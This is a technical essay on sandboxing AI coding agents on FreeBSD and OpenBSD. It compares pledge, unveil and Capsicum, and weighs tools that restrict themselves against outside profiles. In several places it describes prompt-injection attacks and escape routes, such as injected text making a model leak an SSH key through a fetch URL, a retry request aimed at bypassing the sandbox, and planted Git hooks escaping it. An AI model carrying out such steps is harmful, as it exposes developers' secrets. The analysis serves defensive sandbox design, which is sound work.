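The dependence on Bun is the only explanation here that a vendor has given, and it is about the missing native version, not the missing sandbox. The FreeBSD package, which is a Linux program, supports this explanation. Because Linux programs make Linux system calls, Claude Code can't call `cap_enter` directly on FreeBSD and would have to start a separate native program to make the call.

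This obstacle is shrinking. Sumner (2026), in *[JSCOnly] Add FreeBSD cross-compile target*, added FreeBSD support to the build of Bun's JavaScript engine in April 2026. FreeBSD users now have a native port of Bun, and *A script to install the latest version of claude code* describes how one of them extracts the JavaScript from Anthropic's Linux program and runs it with that port. Anthropic doesn't support this method, which also wouldn't provide a sandbox because Claude Code's sandbox code excludes FreeBSD.

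Codex is a stronger test because it is open source and already builds natively on FreeBSD. OpenAI also accepted a fix for the BSDs, whereas Daroussin complained that Chromium's developers almost never did, so an outside developer could propose a BSD sandbox with some hope of success. The contributors who fixed the build hardened Codex's own process but didn't add a sandbox for the commands it runs. This suggests that Codex, like Chromium on FreeBSD, may lack someone willing to write and maintain a sandbox.

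### Few users, and calls that exist in only one kernel

The main reason the vendors haven't written a BSD sandbox themselves is probably that BSD has few users. No vendor has said so, and sgharms's suspicion is a user's guess. FreshPorts shows the Claude Code package on only two watch lists, although most people who install a package never add it to one.

Pledge, unveil and Capsicum each belong to a single kernel, but that alone doesn't explain why mainstream coding agents don't use them, because a vendor will write code for a single system if enough customers use it. Both vendors support Seatbelt, which exists only on macOS. OpenAI also wrote a sandbox for Windows, which Vaughan says uses separate user accounts and restricted permissions that are specific to Windows.

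Claude Code still runs commands unsandboxed on Windows, one of the most widely used desktop systems, unless the developer uses the Linux environment within Windows. Even a large number of users doesn't guarantee a sandbox, so Claude Code's lack of one for FreeBSD needs no special explanation.

Anthropic states that it built its runtime on bubblewrap and Seatbelt, and Codex's code shows a similar choice. These tools restrict unmodified programs on Linux and macOS, so vendors have little reason to bring pledge or Capsicum to those systems. Neither tool provides a working sandbox on FreeBSD or OpenBSD, though, so their availability doesn't explain why agents don't use pledge or Capsicum there.

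### How well the BSD calls would fit

The remaining explanation is that the BSD calls don't suit arbitrary shell commands. No vendor has given this as a reason. The experiments with `cat` and other programs support it for Capsicum, but much less for pledge. The table compares how each system might enforce Codex's default limits:

| Limit | Linux, with bubblewrap | OpenBSD | FreeBSD, with Capsicum |
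|---|---|---|---|
| Read any file | Mount everything read-only | Promise `rpath` | Open the root directory in advance, and translate every path |
| Write only in the workspace | Mount the workspace writable | Unveil it for writing, if unveiled paths survive `exec` | Pass a writable descriptor for the workspace |
| Keep `.git` read-only | Mount it read-only on top | Add a separate `unveil` entry, with the same doubt | No simple way: the workspace descriptor's rights extend to `.git` |
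| Block the network | Use a network with no connections | Leave `inet` and `dns` out of the execpromises | Enter capability mode |

Capsicum can block the network easily, but it would also stop most commands from starting. OpenBSD's pledge and unveil match the policy more closely, apart from the doubt about unveiled paths.

Neither system could easily reproduce Claude Code's list of approved hosts. On OpenBSD, a command would need the `inet` promise to reach a proxy on the same machine, and that promise would also let it connect directly to any server. Under Capsicum, a helper could check host names, but every program that used the network would have to send its requests through the helper.

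Codex's simpler rule of blocking all network access would work on OpenBSD today. If Codex set execpromises without `inet` and `dns`, the kernel would kill the planted test when it tried to connect to the attacker's server. The test could still read the SSH key before then, as it can under Codex on Linux.

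## Whether agent tools should restrict themselves or be restricted from outside

Mainstream coding agents restrict each shell command from outside with a sandbox profile, and a harness on OpenBSD could partly do the same with execpromises. But tools written by the agent's own developers, such as file search and web fetching, could restrict themselves, as `tcpdump` and Chromium's renderers do. The right method for a tool depends mostly on how well its author can predict what access it will need.

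### What a program's author knows

Supporters of self-restriction argue that a program's author knows what access the program needs and can drop access after start-up, change the restriction along with the code, and give each tool only the access it requires. OpenBSD (2017) calls a pledge a second specification of a program's behaviour, embedded in the program. An outsider has to work out that specification by reading the code or watching the program run.

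A small trial on Linux shows how hard this is. In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) gave seven developers an hour to restrict a 115-line C program with seccomp, which they had all used before. The program checks every two seconds whether a port on a remote server is open, logs the result, and renames the log when it gets too long.

| Developer | System calls in the filter | Lines added | Result |
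|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 9 | 19 | Worked, but blocked the call the program makes to exit after an error |
| P2 | 11 | 43 | Worked, and also checked some calls' arguments |
| P3 | 22 | 298 | Worked, and allowed variants for other processors |
| P4 | 1 | 25 | Didn't work |
| P5 | 26 | 57 | Worked, but allowed executing other programs and blocked the exit call |
| P6 | 11 | 58 | Worked |
| P7 | 27 | 45 | Worked, but allowed executing other programs |

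No two filters were the same. P5 and P7 wrote the loosest ones by copying the output of `strace`, which lists the system calls a program makes as it runs. That list includes calls the program needs only while starting. P5 pasted the list into ChatGPT and asked for a filter. The resulting filter stopped the program when it tried to rename its log, because the log hadn't been long enough to rename during the trace and so the list didn't include that call.

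Alhindi and Hallett warn that their sample is too small to generalize from. None of the seven participants had written the program, and the instructions asked them to act as the server's administrator, so the trial also doesn't directly test what a program's author knows. It is better evidence of how hard it is to restrict somebody else's program, which anyone writing an outside profile has to do. Seccomp also made the task harder, because participants had to choose between system calls such as `fstat` and `newfstatat`. Under pledge, `stdio rpath wpath cpath inet` would probably have been enough.

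Developers know less about the people who will run their programs than about the programs themselves. A commenter on Hacker News asked what application developers know about an organization's security policy, and added that the developers may be the ones who put in a back door. If the developer is honest, developer and user should each make part of the decision. The developer of a search tool knows that it only has to read files, while the user or her employer knows which files it may read.

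### Dropping access and changing the code

Some programs need far less access once they have started. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2024) found that the wallpaper program `xwallpaper` begins with six promises, including `inet` and `proc`, and later keeps only `stdio`. A profile imposed from outside has to allow all six until the program ends.

Developers don't always restructure a program so that it can restrict itself more tightly. In the seccomp trial, four participants installed their filter just before the program's main loop and three at the very start. Nobody rearranged the program to open its files and network connection before installing the filter, which would have allowed a tighter one. One participant, P2, had about half an hour left but thought the change too complicated, and wouldn't modify a whole program just to use seccomp properly.

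Agent tools should be able to restrict themselves more easily than long-running programs, because each call is usually one short job. A search tool should get its folder from the harness's settings, restrict itself to that folder, and only then read any files. If it instead unveils whatever path the model asks it to search, an attacker can choose the limit by injecting text into the model's input.

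Adding restrictions inside a program can also lead its developers to improve it. *going full pledge*, a 2015 post by an OpenBSD developer on the blog flak, gives the example of `patch`, which applies changes to source files. `patch` used to run the text editor `ed` to handle one old format. Because `ed` can run shell commands, a malicious change file that got past `patch`'s checks could run them too. Adding pledge led the developers to make `patch` do the edits itself, without executing anything. The post argues that an outside profile would probably have permitted `ed`, because `patch` normally ran it.

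On 7 October 2026, OpenBSD similarly removed some debugging and logging features from `isakmpd`, a daemon that negotiates encrypted network connections, so that pledge and unveil could limit the damage from undiscovered bugs (OpenBSD). Only a program's maintainers can decide that a feature isn't worth the access it requires.

The drawback of self-restriction is that a change to the operating system can break restrictions built into programs. When OpenBSD removed the `tmppath` promise in March 2026, *OpenBSD Errata* (bluhm, 2026) warned users that they might have to update some ports before using the new kernel. An administrator can correct an outside profile by editing a text file, but changing a compiled-in promise requires rebuilding the program. This matters less for a harness, because its developers already ship frequent updates.

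### Separate limits need separate processes

Pledge and Capsicum restrict a whole process, so tools that share a process also share its limits. *Threadbox* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2025) gives the example of a web application whose login page needs to read files and use the network, while its logout page needs only the network. If one process handles both pages, it has to keep both kinds of access.

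A harness that searches files and fetches web pages in one process needs pledge's `rpath` and `inet` promises, which together are enough to read an SSH key and send it over the network.

Threadbox is an experimental Linux module that restricts individual threads. A developer can limit a single Python function by adding one line above it. The function then runs in its own restricted thread. Alhindi and Hallett tested the module on a web application with a known flaw in its file parser. They uploaded a file containing a hidden command, and the kernel killed the server when the parser tried to run the command.

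That result would be awkward for a coding agent, because a bad search would end the whole session. Threads also share memory, so an attacker who can run machine code in one thread may be able to tamper with another that has more access. Separate processes avoid both problems. A harness already starts a process for each shell command, so starting one for each search or fetch tool should add little work.

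### How many programs restrict themselves

Self-restriction protects nobody if developers don't use it. For their 2024 study, Alhindi and Hallett searched the source code of nearly every package on four systems for calls to the main sandboxing mechanisms. They also counted the sandboxed processes on a newly installed copy of each system:

| System | Packages | Packages that call a sandbox | Sandboxed processes after start-up |
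|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 11 | 59,893 | 406 (0.68%) | 5 of 120 |
| Fedora 37 | 63,706 | 396 (0.62%) | 16 of 137 |
| OpenBSD 7.3 | 7,700 | 114 (1.48%) | 33 of 36 |
| FreeBSD 13.2 | 30,763 | 43 (0.14%) | 3 of 47 |

Many more packages depend on a sandboxed package, from 17 percent on Debian to 45 percent on FreeBSD. But these figures are weak evidence of the packages' own safety, because a program counts even if it only occasionally runs a sandboxed `ssh`.

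The package counts are rough. The search covered C, C++ and shell files, so it could miss programs in other languages, and it counted 97 versions of Firefox on Debian separately. It also seems to have counted Firefox on FreeBSD as a Capsicum user, although val's Capsicum sandbox never got past a prototype. A source code search can find calls that never run.

Even so, the numbers are low enough that a harness can't rely on the compilers and package managers it runs to restrict themselves. OpenBSD's 33 out of 36 processes suggest that adoption can be almost complete when one project maintains both the kernel and the programs. A harness's developers have similar control over their own tools, but not over everything a shell might run.

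### Why let a program set its own limits?

In vermaden's discussion of Capsicum in March 2026, the commenter adiabatichottub asked, "Why trust a program to set its own capabilities?" The commenter preferred that a parent process, such as the user's shell, set limits that its children inherit and can only tighten.

When a program is buggy but not malicious, the parent process relies on it to restrict itself before any hostile input arrives. Cholewiński (2016), in *pledge(2) patches*, made a similar point when another programmer asked why anyone would need protection from their own code. Pledge guards against behavior the developer didn't expect, such as running an attacker's code after opening a malformed file. The parent also loses nothing by letting the program add limits, because if the developer forgets them, the program keeps the access the parent gave it.

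Pledge is opt-in, as kees (2015) points out in *evolution of seccomp*, and a program that is hostile from the start won't opt in. The parent process has to set the limits for such a program, as adiabatichottub suggested, and Capsicum, Landlock and execpromises already allow this.

Prompt injection often causes a model to send a hostile request to a trustworthy tool. A search tool that has already limited itself to the workspace can't find an SSH key stored elsewhere, whatever the request. Self-restriction therefore works here even though the tool has no bug, as long as the model doesn't set the limits.

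A malicious library inside a trustworthy tool is harder to contain. Some libraries run code as soon as a tool loads them, which may be before the tool calls `pledge`. Developers can make the tool restrict itself before it loads the library, but those limits must still allow the loading. Otherwise, they also need a profile imposed from outside the tool.

### Profiles for commands nobody can predict

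Supporters of outside profiles also point out that nobody knows in advance what a shell will need, since one command may run a compiler and the next may delete a folder. Whoever writes the profile can't predict this any better than the shell's author, but can decide what the task permits, for example writing in `/home/ana/shop` and using no network. If a command needs more, it fails, and the developer can decide whether to allow it.

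Such a profile avoids much of Anderson's objection that outside policies repeat what the program's code already expresses. It describes what the developer wants for a project, so it doesn't have to change when Cargo does. It still has to include the libraries and caches that ordinary programs use, and mistakes are likely there.

Users and organizations also want one policy they can inspect. A company with 200 developers can't read the source code of every tool to find its pledges. On OpenBSD, `ps` marks each pledged process with a `p`, and the accounting log puts a `U` beside processes that unveil stopped from opening a file (OpenBSD). But neither mark shows what the process is allowed to do.

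Even a single policy can be hard to read, as Claude Code's 20-page macOS profile shows. A harness generates the profile from settings that can be much shorter, and a company can review those instead. It then has to trust the vendor to translate the settings correctly, so it should also try forbidden actions to check that the sandbox blocks them. Self-restricting programs can also give a company some control over the policy, as the OpenBSD port of Chromium does with its files in `/etc/chromium`.

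The remaining argument for restricting tools from outside is that existing programs need no changes. This holds for Seatbelt, bubblewrap and Landlock, but only partly on OpenBSD. The *unveilro* launcher (Steele, 2019) applies unveil from outside and can read extra paths for each program from a settings file. It doesn't support statically linked programs. By default, it also keeps the program from executing anything else, so it wouldn't suit a shell without further settings. Steele recommends it only as a last resort and considers changing a program's source code safer.

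OpenBSD's warning that hiding files from arbitrary programs is dangerous also has some merit, because a build tool that can't read its settings might use different ones without reporting an error. In most cases, though, the developer will see a failed command, which is an acceptable drawback when running code that nobody has read.

### Four tools compared

The table applies both methods to four tools working on the project in `/home/ana/shop`. The promises are based on OpenBSD's manual, and a real program might need a few more.

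| Tool and method | Promises or descriptors | Paths | Who can write the policy | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File search, by itself | `stdio rpath`, or a read-only descriptor for the workspace | The workspace | The tool's author | Secrets in the workspace |
| File search, from outside | `stdio rpath` as execpromises | The workspace and system libraries | The harness's developers | Secrets in the workspace |
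| Web fetch, by itself | `stdio inet dns`, or a Casper channel to one host | None, once it has loaded its certificates | The tool's author | Any server under pledge, one host under Casper |
| Web fetch, from outside | `stdio rpath inet dns` as execpromises | Libraries and certificates | The harness's developers | Any server, unless a proxy checks hosts |
| Git commit with hooks, by itself | `stdio rpath wpath cpath fattr getpw proc exec` | The workspace, Git's settings and the programs hooks use | Git's developers | Everything the user can reach, through a hook |
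| Git commit with hooks, from outside | The same promises, as execpromises | The workspace, with `.git/hooks` read-only | The harness's developers or an organization | The project and its history |
| General shell, by itself | The same promises, plus `tty` | Unknown in advance | The shell's developers | Everything the user can reach, through other programs |
| General shell, from outside | The same promises, as execpromises | The workspace for writing, system tools for reading | The harness's developers, the user or an organization | The workspace |

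The paths in the outside rows are accurate only if path limits survive `exec`. On OpenBSD they may not, in which case every row with `rpath` also exposes all the files the user can read.

File search suits self-restriction best because the tool only needs to read one folder, and its author knows this when writing it. That folder may still contain secrets, such as a database password in a settings file, and neither self-restriction nor outside restriction hides them unless somebody lists the files to hide.

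A web fetcher that restricts itself can read its certificates, give up `rpath`, and only then contact a server. A launcher can't time this change, so its profile has to allow both `rpath` and `inet` throughout.

Even a well-restricted fetcher can leak data while working correctly. Injected text could lead the model to request a URL on an attacker's server with a stolen password appended. Preventing this requires limiting which hosts the fetcher can contact. Casper can enforce the limit, as Freeland shows for a single host, but the user or her employer has to supply the list of allowed hosts.

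Git is harder to restrict from within because it runs hooks, which are programs that start at set moments, such as before a commit. A hook might format the code or run the whole test suite, so Git's developers can't know what permissions hooks will need. If Git pledged itself without setting execpromises, each hook would start with no restrictions.

The developer of `gmid`, a small server that can run scripts for its visitors, faced a similar problem. Under seccomp and Capsicum, the scripts would have inherited the server's limits and might have failed, so he split the server into two processes and left the one that starts scripts unrestricted. With pledge he could restrict both, because the scripts start without a pledge. Alhindi and Hallett count this as a security advantage, and it is one for scripts chosen by the server's owner, but it would also let a hook planted by an injected command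 escape the sandbox.

The developer of `gmid` needed 549 lines to sandbox it with seccomp, 96 with pledge and unveil together, and 28 with Capsicum. The Capsicum figure doesn't include the work of splitting the server.

An outside profile handles Git hooks better because it covers Git and everything Git starts. It can't make all of `.git` read-only, as Codex does, because Git has to write there to record a commit, but it can make the `hooks` folder and Git's settings read-only and leave the rest writable. Alternatively, the harness could commit with hooks turned off and run their checks as a separate shell command.

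A general-purpose shell gains little from restricting itself. The *going full pledge* post accepts that `ksh`, OpenBSD's shell, has to start programs and change files, so pledge can only take away its network calls. flak's example is a web server's shell, confined to a directory with few programs in it. But on a developer's machine, a hijacked shell could run `nc`, which wouldn't inherit the shell's pledge and could connect to any server, so only limits that child programs inherit would help.

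### Using both

A harness can start every command under an external profile that sets the maximum permissions for any command. Fixed-purpose tools, such as search and fetch, can then restrict themselves further by dropping any remaining permissions they don't need.

On OpenBSD, the harness could set the outer limit for promises as soon as it starts. Passing `NULL` as the first argument leaves its own access alone. Without error checks, the calls might look like this:

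```c
/* when the harness starts */
pledge(NULL, "stdio rpath wpath cpath fattr flock getpw tty "
    "proc exec unveil inet dns error");

/* in a child process, just before it executes a shell */
pledge(NULL, "stdio rpath wpath cpath fattr flock getpw tty "
    "proc exec unveil error");

/* inside the search tool */
unveil(workspace, "r");
pledge("stdio rpath", NULL);
```

The outer limit includes `inet` and `dns` because the web fetcher needs them, and the child process removes both before starting a shell. It includes `unveil` so that the search tool can limit which files it can access. The `error` promise lets programs keep running when their own pledges are broader than the outer limit, but the search tool drops `error`, so a violation still kills it.

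The harness can't raise its execpromises later. An injected request to retry a command without the sandbox would therefore fail, but a retry that the developer approved would fail too. She would have to run that command herself in another terminal.

This design doesn't reliably hide the SSH key from shell commands on OpenBSD, whereas Landlock could hide it on Linux. On FreeBSD, a jail could serve as the outside profile, and Capsicum could restrict the search and fetch tools inside the jail.

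Self-restriction and outside restriction stop different attacks. If a malicious file exploits a bug in the search tool, the tool's own limits keep the attacker from writing to the project, even though the outside profile allows it. If a model runs a hostile script, only the outside profile applies. Developers will sometimes have to work out which layer blocked a program, so self-restriction makes sense only for a few tools with clear purposes. Claude Code's built-in file tools would be good candidates, because its command sandbox doesn't cover them.

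### Both methods depend on the kernel

Whether an agent tool restricts itself or is restricted from outside, the restriction is only as reliable as the kernel that enforces it. In 2026, FreeBSD and OpenBSD both fixed flaws that could have weakened this kind of sandbox.

In June, FreeBSD (2026) announced that capability mode in every supported version had failed to restrict `sigqueue`, a system call for sending signals. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in FreeBSD* (2026) explains that a sandboxed process could use this flaw to interfere with programs outside its sandbox. A month earlier, FreeBSD (2026) had also fixed a flaw in a helper outside the kernel, the Casper service that a web fetcher would use to reach the network.

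FreeBSD's *Jail chroot escape via fd exchange with a different jail* (2026) describes a flaw that let processes in two jails exchange directory descriptors if an administrator had given both jails access to a shared folder. Someone who runs each agent in its own jail might well set up such a folder so that the agents can exchange files.

Two other bugs affected `execve`, which every launcher depends on. FreeBSD's *Local privilege escalation via execve()* (2026) describes a memory error that might let an ordinary user become the superuser. FreeBSD's *Local privilege escalation via execve(2) TOCTOU race* (2026) describes a brief moment, while a setuid program starts, when another process belonging to the same user can reach its memory.

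Self-restriction can also protect the kernel, as the setuid flaw shows. A shell in a jail might have been able to exploit that flaw, but a search tool in capability mode probably couldn't, because a setuid program started from that mode doesn't gain its owner's privileges. A tool that can use fewer kernel features can reach fewer kernel bugs, and a general shell needs many features.

OpenBSD's March 2026 fixes to pledge also stopped paths containing `..` from leading out of the time-zone folder that pledged programs may read (OpenBSD, 2026).

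The outside profile and the tool's own limits both depend on the kernel, so a bug that gives an attacker control of it defeats both, even when they are used together. A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel, but an attacker may still escape through a bug in the software that runs the virtual machine. A separate computer, such as the one in wal.sh's setup, keeps the developer's keys off the agent's machine.
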